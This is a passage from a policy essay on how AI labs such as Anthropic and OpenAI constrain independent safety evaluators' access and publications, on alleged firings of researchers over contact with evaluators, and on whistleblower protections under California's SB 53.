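Financial independence won't help evaluators much if they can't get the access they need or publish their findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over evaluators' publications, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

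OpenAI's agreements give assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company approves each member of the assessor's team. Apollo's six researchers have four months and can speak freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

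That rule could stop a frightened employee from reporting confidentially through the evaluators. Thezvi explains that Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to evaluators.

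SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators among the people who can receive protected reports. A safety researcher who told Apollo about a hidden danger could have less legal protection than one who told the attorney general, and could lose the same unvested shares. California could add approved evaluators to the list. Until it does, labs could promise in staff contracts not to dismiss anyone for answering an evaluator's questions honestly, and to pay for the lost equity if an arbitrator found they had broken that promise.
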